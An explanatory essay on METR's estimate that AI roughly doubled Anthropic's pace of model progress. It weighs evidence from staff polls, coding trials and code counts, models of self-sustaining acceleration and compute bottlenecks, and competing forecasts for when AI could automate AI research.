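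Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. Its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, gave at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

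Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. That holds only if the chart dates older and newer models the same way. Models finish training months before release, so a chart that dated recent models by the end of training and older ones by release would show a steeper rise than really took place.

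METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, about 80 per cent according to Infobae, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's researchers said that AI helps them mainly as an assistant and seldom contributes entirely by itself, though the evaluators saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

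Staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

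Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, the published argument rests mainly on the AECI. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying the details were commercially sensitive, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but according to the opening of METR's report, reprinted by the German site uncutnews.ch in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of this evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at Anthropic and METR were unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment, and METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

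Discoveries get harder and progress has depended on growing compute, so METR would have expected a speed-up this large to need a remarkable increase in some other input. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also read the private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

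### Other explanations for the acceleration

According to uncutnews.ch, METR gives three reasons it could be overstating the acceleration: causes other than AI may have contributed more than it thinks, the AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 per cent above the one METR measured for that period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR could also be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further very recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

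AI progress can also accelerate because people invent a new training method without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, a human invention.

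The other leading companies describe a smaller effect. Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end speed-up in October, and Pachocki credits automation with only a smaller part of OpenAI's pretraining gains in 2026. METR's finding is compatible with both reports because it concerns one company, and Pachocki was discussing pretraining, whereas the AECI also reflects reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's figures don't show that every leading company has doubled its pace.

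The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but one estimate in the same collection is that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90 per cent.

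These inputs can explain a speed-up only if they grow faster than before, because the old rate of progress already depended on their steady growth. Under Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, a company that adds only labour needs about 3.2 times as much as the old trend would have given it to progress 1.9 times as fast. If it also has twice the experiment compute of the old trend, it needs about 1.8 times the labour, and the extra compute accounts for almost half of the acceleration. METR may have looked into this, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

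### From more labour to faster progress

A 12-fold gain in a poll and a twofold gain on an index can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. The labour multiplier is how much more research work a company gets done with AI help, and the progress multiplier is how much faster its models improve as a result. Progress normally speeds up less than labour does, because some progress comes from compute, which extra labour doesn't supply, and because extra researchers partly repeat one another's work or move on to less promising ideas.

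Suppose that a third of progress comes from growing compute and two thirds from research, and that research output grows as the square root of labour. If M is the labour multiplier and P the progress multiplier, then

P = 1/3 + (2/3) × √M

If progress speeds up 1.7-fold while compute still contributes 0.33, research must contribute 1.37 instead of 0.67, or 2.05 times as much. Output grows only as the square root of labour, so this takes 2.05², or about 4.2, times the labour. The 1.7-fold speed-up is close to METR's estimate of AI's own effect at Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 on the index, it adds about 0.7, so its progress multiplier is about 1.7.

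| Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.6 |

Under these assumptions, even the Slack polls taken at face value imply a progress multiplier of 2.6, which is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The gains that staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 were half as large and imply a multiplier of 2.0, which fits at least as well, so the index can't show which poll is right. The top row is relevant to Google's report, because a company whose AI added 50 per cent to its research labour would progress only 15 per cent faster, and a noisy index could easily fail to show a change of that size.

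If research output grew as the cube root of labour instead of the square root, a 1.7-fold speed-up would take 8.6 times the labour, about double the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the exponent from spending, because in a company that divides its research budget sensibly, the exponent equals labour's share of that budget. An estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models, which would point to the cube root. If compute supplied half of progress instead of a third, the same speed-up would take 5.8 times the labour even with the square root.

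A 12-fold gain is also hard to reconcile with an ordinary working day. A researcher doing the same mix of tasks as before could finish it 12 times faster only if everything AI can't shorten, including meetings, reading and waiting for experiments, took up at most a twelfth of the old working time. More likely, people have changed which tasks they do. METR (2026) therefore surveyed technical workers about gains in both speed, which is the difference in how long tasks take, and value, which is what the person, the team or its leaders would find worthwhile. Someone who uses an agent to draw twenty charts in a morning may be working many times faster than by hand, but without the agent they would have drawn only two, so the gain in value may be much smaller.

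### What trials and code counts show

Randomised trials avoid the problem of asking people how much faster they feel, and the best-known one surprised almost everyone. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It assigned each task at random to allow or forbid AI tools, which at the time meant mainly Cursor Pro, an AI-assisted code editor, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results:

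| Who estimated the effect | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, as a forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, as a forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
| The trial itself | 19% longer |

Developers took about 71 minutes with AI to finish a task that took an hour without it, but afterward believed they had taken 48. The tools they used predate the present generation of agents, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is to a researcher at the end of 2026. Their misjudgment is still relevant, since nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

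METR tried again with later tools, but the trial had become difficult to run. In its February update, METR (2026) reports some evidence of a speed-up in the raw results and thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the gain. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure time per task for developers who ran several agents at once. Developers who gain the most from AI may also be the least likely to sign up, because they lose the most by working without it on half their tasks.

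Without good trials, researchers rely on self-reports and counts of code. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and about four times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They think the upward trend is clear but the sizes of the gains are hard to interpret.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this implies a researcher uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, under every standard economic model he tried. In the simplest model of this kind, if coding accounts for a share s of research output, eight times as much code multiplies the output by 8^s, which is 2 when s is a third and 2.8 when it is a half. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, eight times the code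 would mean eight times the research.

The argument holds only if each new line of code is worth as much as an old one and the new code is no more verbose. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A March study in METR's *Notes* gives one reason for doubt. It found that software project maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automated coding test. Anthropic counted only merged code, which excludes the worst changes, but a company that merges eight times as much code may also review each change less closely.

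However large the current speedup from agents is, it may not last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and people still have to pick the higher ones. A burst of improvements soon after a new model arrives can therefore overstate the gains to expect over the following year, unless the next model can make improvements that this one can't.

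### When the speed-up feeds itself

A faster pace could be a one-off gain, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Economists study the difference with a formula for how ideas accumulate, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments. The exponent a measures how much discovery responds to effort, and b measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

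growth rate = R^a / A^b

If R stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, which is why many industries have needed more and more researchers to sustain steady progress. AI adds a feedback loop because better algorithms produce better AI researchers. In the simplest case, research effort rises in proportion to A, so we can replace R with A. The growth rate then becomes A^(a−b), which rises over time only if a is greater than b.

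| a | b | Growth rate after efficiency improves tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 times as fast |

Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities would keep growing faster even if human labour and chips stopped growing. If the exponents never changed, A would reach infinity in a finite time. That is impossible, so a or b would have to change at some point, and the acceleration could be large but temporary.

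In this model, whether research accelerates by itself depends on the exponents a and b, not on whether people take part. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The model implies that he was too certain, because a fully automated laboratory would still slow down if b were greater than a. A laboratory where people choose every experiment could already be accelerating by itself if its AI assistants improved quickly enough.

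Cunningham and colleagues test the condition against data by splitting the loop into three links and multiplying them. The first is the return to research, a divided by b. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady growth. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second link is the effect of efficiency on capability. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research effort rises for each extra point. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points have to raise research effort tenfold, which is about 15 per cent per point on a logarithmic scale. From reported gains in engineers' productivity since coding agents appeared, they estimate that the current figure is about 9 per cent. At that rate, 15 points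 raise research effort less than fourfold, and the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

The economists call this a rough calculation, and it is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers pretraining alone. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from frontier models, and research effort has still tripled, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, almost exactly the current figure. The economists also cite a tenfold estimate for all of training, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the condition already holds. Faster growth in research effort than they assumed would raise the threshold again. They also think the gain per point has been increasing lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Parker Whitfill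 and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, write in a short note published by METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

METR's measurement at Anthropic can't settle whether AI progress is self-amplifying, because speed and self-amplification are separate properties. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In its simplest model, raising the general productivity of research makes progress faster without changing that number. One company could therefore double its pace by adopting good AI assistants once and then see the gain fade, while another could pass the critical point with progress that still looked ordinary. A growth rate that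 keeps rising after each new model would distinguish the second company from the first, but Anthropic's record since October 2025 is too short to show this clearly.

The speedup also depends on which parts of the work AI helps with. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency, and growth would then stop until AI learned to help with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in such spurts, with the largest gains in work whose results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

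They also distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those useful in the wider economy. An AI could get extremely good at optimising code, which would keep the feedback loop going, while improving much more slowly at everything else. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so such a narrow acceleration would look much the same in its data as a general one.

### Whether scarce chips would stop it

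The formula treats research effort as one quantity, but AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a company can copy an agent much more easily than it can build a data centre. If AI labour grows a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed, the effect depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, the two can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer one limits how far research effort can grow. The table shows the growth in research effort when labour and compute start with equal weight and only labour grows.

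| Growth in AI labour | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | 32-fold | 1.998-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort R can never more than double, however many agents the company runs. R stops growing while A^b continues to rise, so the growth rate falls and the feedback dies out even if a is far above b. With an elasticity of 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, limited chips slow the feedback but don't necessarily stop it. If the number of chips is fixed, research effort rises only as labour^0.55, so growth accelerates only if a is more than about 1.8 times b.

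Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When the price of chips changes relative to researchers' pay, a company shifts its spending more if it can easily substitute one for the other. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to the data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive. Four companies over eleven years provide few observations, and data from a period when people did all the research may not predict what happens when millions of agents do it.

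The main unknown is whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more and more experiments and compute limits progress less than the table suggests. If ideas can be tested only near the size of the latest training run, each test needs more compute with every generation, and a shortage of chips slows research more. This second possibility is a serious one for new architectures, because some methods show their advantage only at scale, as in Davidson's example of the mixture of experts. It matters less for work such as speeding up existing code, where a single machine may be enough to check the result. Better research taste would also let researchers learn more from a fixed stock of chips, so whether compute or judgement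 is the tighter limit could differ between companies.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against an imminent slowdown. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in the conclusion. A year is also a short period for this question, because a ceiling like the one in the last column of the table starts to limit progress only once AI labour has grown far beyond experiment compute, and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

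In practice the number of chips isn't fixed, because better models earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model, where revenue pays for compute and data, which raise capabilities further. They expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows faster than before.

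## When the changeover could come

Forecasts of when AI will be able to take over research, or all office work, range from early 2027 to the 2040s. The forecasters have mostly read the same evidence, but they give different dates because they disagree about what present models still lack.

### What each assumption implies

The simplest assumption is that present methods need only more compute, and not much of it. In this scenario, AI that can run research needs 44 times the effective compute of today's models, the same increase that would extend a 16-hour horizon to a working month. If physical compute grows threefold a year, it would close that gap in 3.4 years even if methods stopped improving, so an outsider can use chip supply to estimate the latest date. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, the wait is 16 months. If AI assistance doubled the pace of efficiency gains, from sixfold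 a year to 36-fold, the wait would be 10 months, six months shorter.

Known methods might instead be enough in principle but need too much compute. If they needed 100,000 times more than is available, growth in compute alone would take more than ten years to close the gap, and money, chips or power would probably run out first. The date would then depend on how fast researchers reduce the compute that training needs. If they cut it sixfold a year while the compute supply kept growing, the wait would be four years. If AI doubled the pace of those reductions, the wait would be a year and a half shorter.

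If present methods lack an idea that nobody has had yet, a forecaster can only guess the chance of finding it each year. At 10 per cent a year, the idea could come in the first year, but the chance of having found it reaches 50 per cent only after 6.6 years. AI assistance raises the chance if it lets researchers try more ideas. But the agents in the shadow evaluations discarded approaches on weak evidence, so similar agents could discard the right one. Once somebody has the idea, the changeover might follow quickly, because companies may already own enough chips to use it.

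| What is missing | Wait at the present pace | If AI doubles the pace of research | If a chip shortage halves all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 times the effective compute | 16 months | 10 months | 31 months |
| 100,000 times the effective compute | 4 years | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| A new idea, with a 10% chance each year | 6.6 years (even odds) | 3.3 years | 13 years |

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI describes how the pace could jump without a changeover. He thinks the usual picture, in which AI gradually replaces researchers at every stage, misses the possibility of a sudden change in one kind of work, algorithmic research on pretraining. After the sudden run of mathematics results from OpenAI's models, he could conceive of a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. An avalanche that cut the compute needed for training tenfold would shorten the wait for either compute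 threshold in the table by about ten months. However, a pretraining idea is harder to check than a proof, and Pachocki gives no probability for an avalanche.

### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still thought the changeover was probably more than a year away. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared events with AI 2027, the group's detailed scenario of AI-run research, and found them moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and most bullish forecaster, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A SAR is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

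The August forecasts relied most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolated the uplift minus 1:

wait = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the whole coding staff, and d is the time U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median guesses of 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for d give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. If U were 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be September 2027. If U were 2 but d were 3.5 months, the group's corrected figure from the same surveys, the date would be November 2027.

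Three months later the group replaced these forecasts because of METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used six methods:

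| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The rising share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
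| Davidson's toy model | A runaway feedback loop through software alone | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method estimates when AI will choose experiments as well as a top researcher does. In the August settings, the best researcher's taste was worth about four times a median researcher's, and AI's taste rose steadily with its general ability. But taste is hard to measure. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Agents did much worse in the shadow evaluations, where no program could check whether an idea was good.

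The automation-level method extends Anthropic's chart. Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100 per cent in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 99 per cent around June 2027. The group's date falls between those two dates. But Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area, so the method has to assume that this last step follows soon after the others.

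The filtered model gives the earliest date. The group runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters, discards those that do not match METR's estimate, and takes the SAR dates from the rest. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The dates move later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Filtering is a sound way to update if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But the remaining simulations were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

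To raise a prior of 4 per cent to even odds, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with a speed-up of 1.7 or more as with a smaller one. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, AI's own contribution would be 1.24. The six methods are not independent checks on this point, because nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's index or on what its staff say.

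The labour-uplift method, which relies on staff reports, gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think the reports may be too optimistic but the exponential curve too cautious, because it leaves out the effect of automation on the growth rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, points out that faster research uses up easy discoveries faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour just to hold progress at double speed. She puts the present uplift at around tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. If each gain keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning also implies that progress would slow towards its old pace if the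 uplift stopped growing.

Others revised their forecasts less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much, and notes that even in the AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

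Data from real work give a later date. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that influential forecasts have AI completing years-long human jobs by next year, while agents inside OpenAI and Google work on a scale of minutes or hours. If the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month around June 2029. The 80% horizon barely moved, so it gives no comparable date. The 2029 date assumes that agents must finish month-long projects alone before they can run research, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI assistants to speed up progress before then.

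### Forecasts centred on 2032

Thomas Kwa of METR doubted that anyone could estimate all the inputs to the AI Futures Model. It has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, can by itself move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. He built an alternative with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so their output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99 per cent. The share depends on effective compute:

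f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how readily further gains turn into automation. Kwa guessed that f was between 25 and 50 per cent in January 2026 and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, from 2.6-fold growth in chips and fivefold growth in efficiency. If that rate held, and f started in the middle of his range, the date would depend on v as follows:

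| 1/v | Rise in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | End of 2028 |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | September 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | May 2034 |

Kwa's simulations also account for slower growth in chips and staff after 2029, and for automation speeding up the search for better methods. The median simulation passes 99 per cent in 2032. To get a date after 2036, he has to assume both that automation comes slowly and that discoveries get harder quickly. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, by which he means that compute and staff stop growing quickly around 2030, no new architecture arrives, and companies find no new kind of training worth their money.

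Kwa published the model in February, so it does not include METR's findings at Anthropic. They are fairly easy to add, because in his model f/(1 − f) equals the labour uplift minus 1, where f is the share of tasks AI does. In the middle of his range, f/(1 − f) was 0.6 in January. If a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a labour uplift of 4.2, as one set of assumptions implies, it had risen to 3.2 by November. It must reach 99 for AI to do 99 per cent of the tasks. At the same exponential rate, that would happen around July 2028, about four years before Kwa's median. If AI was already doing half the tasks in January, it would happen in spring 2029. So most of the difference between the forecasts of Kwa and the AI Futures Project comes from how much weight a forecaster gives to ten months of data from one company.

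Nesov's forecast, from early 2026, also has a median of 2032 to 2033, but he bases it on the supply of compute. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or runaway self-improvement arrives in 2026 or 2027, and about 10 per cent for each year after that until 2032. If each figure assumes that neither has happened yet, the total chance by the end of 2032 is 47 per cent. He expects the yearly odds to be notably lower from 2032 to 2038, and lower still afterwards.

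Nesov ties his odds to the growth of compute because he thinks most of the probability lies in breakthroughs nobody can foresee, or in abilities that appear once developers have enough compute. New compute makes some discoveries possible, and researchers soon make the easy ones. The rest need new concepts and take years. His forecast therefore allows for both a threshold that more compute would cross and a missing idea that people would have to find. He had already considered the automation of routine AI research and kept his dates, because he thinks a clearer picture of how AGI might arrive early doesn't make an early arrival more likely. METR's measurements show faster progress as well as a mechanism, so they are a harder test of that view than anything he was answering.

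### Chips, power and revenue

The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Chipmakers could support this growth because they already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their factories to making AI chips. Developers also had a vast stock of digital text to train on. Both reserves can run out, and further growth then needs new factories and new text.

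Nesov expects the compute available to each leading company to grow two- to fourfold a year until 2029, then more slowly until 2035, and more slowly again after that unless AGI arrives. Growth is limited partly by revenue. He associates annual revenue of $100 billion with training systems that draw 2 to 5 gigawatts, and $1 trillion with 30 to 50 gigawatts. He thinks that even if a company had the money, suppliers would need until the mid-2030s to build a single system of that larger size with one generation of chips.

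Better chips can make up for some missing power. In early 2026 no company seemed to be planning a single 5-gigawatt system for 2028 or 2029, and Nesov had taken this as a sign that the trend would slow. He changed his mind because Nvidia designed its next generation of AI chips to train models using numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16. He estimates that this yields two to four times as much computing per gigawatt as he had expected, so a 2-gigawatt system would be enough to keep up with the trend.

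Prices suggest that demand for computing power was already straining supply in 2026. Todd notes that rents had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, then rose by 30 per cent in four months. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten agents of GPT-5's level, so each agent cost about 20 cents an hour, compared with about $50 for a white-collar worker in the United States. If agents came close to replacing such workers, buyers could bid chip prices much higher, and AI companies would pay more for their own experiments. Higher prices would also reward building more data centres.

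AI companies are already short of compute. Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, Second Thoughts reports, and the company has taken over a large data centre that Elon Musk's xAI could not fill. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. At that monthly growth rate, the figure would reach almost $800,000 a day after a year, so either growth will slow or agents will use chips that would otherwise run experiments. Researchers seem willing to trade some compute for agents. When they were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, their median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute.

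A slowdown in compute growth would lengthen the wait most clearly if scale is enough. If the threshold lies within reach of the present build-out, developers would cross it before the money runs short, but if it lies just beyond, the wait could stretch by years. For this reason, some people inside AI companies have described their forecasts as having two peaks, one during the build-out and one long after it. If more efficient methods have to close most of the gap, the effect depends on whether researchers can keep improving them without more chips. Halving the growth of compute alone would lengthen the four-year wait in the table to about five years, and halving the growth of efficiency as well would lengthen it to eight. If a new idea is needed, a compute shortage would matter only to the extent that finding the idea takes large experiments.

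Forecasters can also be misled by a temporary surge in compute. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted in the spring that a large scale-up in training compute would make AI progress faster in 2026 than in 2025. If such a scale-up had caused all the acceleration, companies could not repeat it every year. METR concluded that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so a compute surge would not explain the acceleration there.

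### The case for several decades

In 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can automate all remote work, with a 30 per cent chance of it happening within ten. Remote work earns perhaps $20 trillion a year worldwide, about 200 times Nvidia's revenue from AI chips in 2024. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

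For his other estimate, he assumed that automating people's jobs would take at least as much computing as their brains perform, because AI still learns less efficiently than people do. If chip prices keep improving at the current rate, then in 20 years' time $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly over whether research can speed itself up. Erdil gave only about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without a large increase in chips. He thought the need for experiments and data would hold research back, and that a researcher's job was not much easier to automate than remote work in general. He therefore expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's twofold figure is far below tenfold, but it counts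 against that expectation, because most of the economy still runs without AI agents. But the figure comes from well-specified tasks, and Erdil's strongest point was that real jobs involve many details that such tasks leave out.

The latest dates come from a question about all mainly non-physical work, not just AI research. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in spring 2026 when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047 if it happens this century, and the median expert said 2050. A single occupation in which AI lagged would be enough to delay that milestone. AI could take over AI research years earlier, so a person could consistently forecast 2047 for this question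 and 2028 for the changeover.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The same panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Its median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in May. The median expert gave even odds of the horizon reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At METR's average pace since 2023, the horizon would have doubled from the Mythos result to eight hours by September 2026.

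In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores a wider set of predictions against 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's target for having an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028, which is 16 months away. If that also took up to three times as long as promised, it could slip as far as November 2030.

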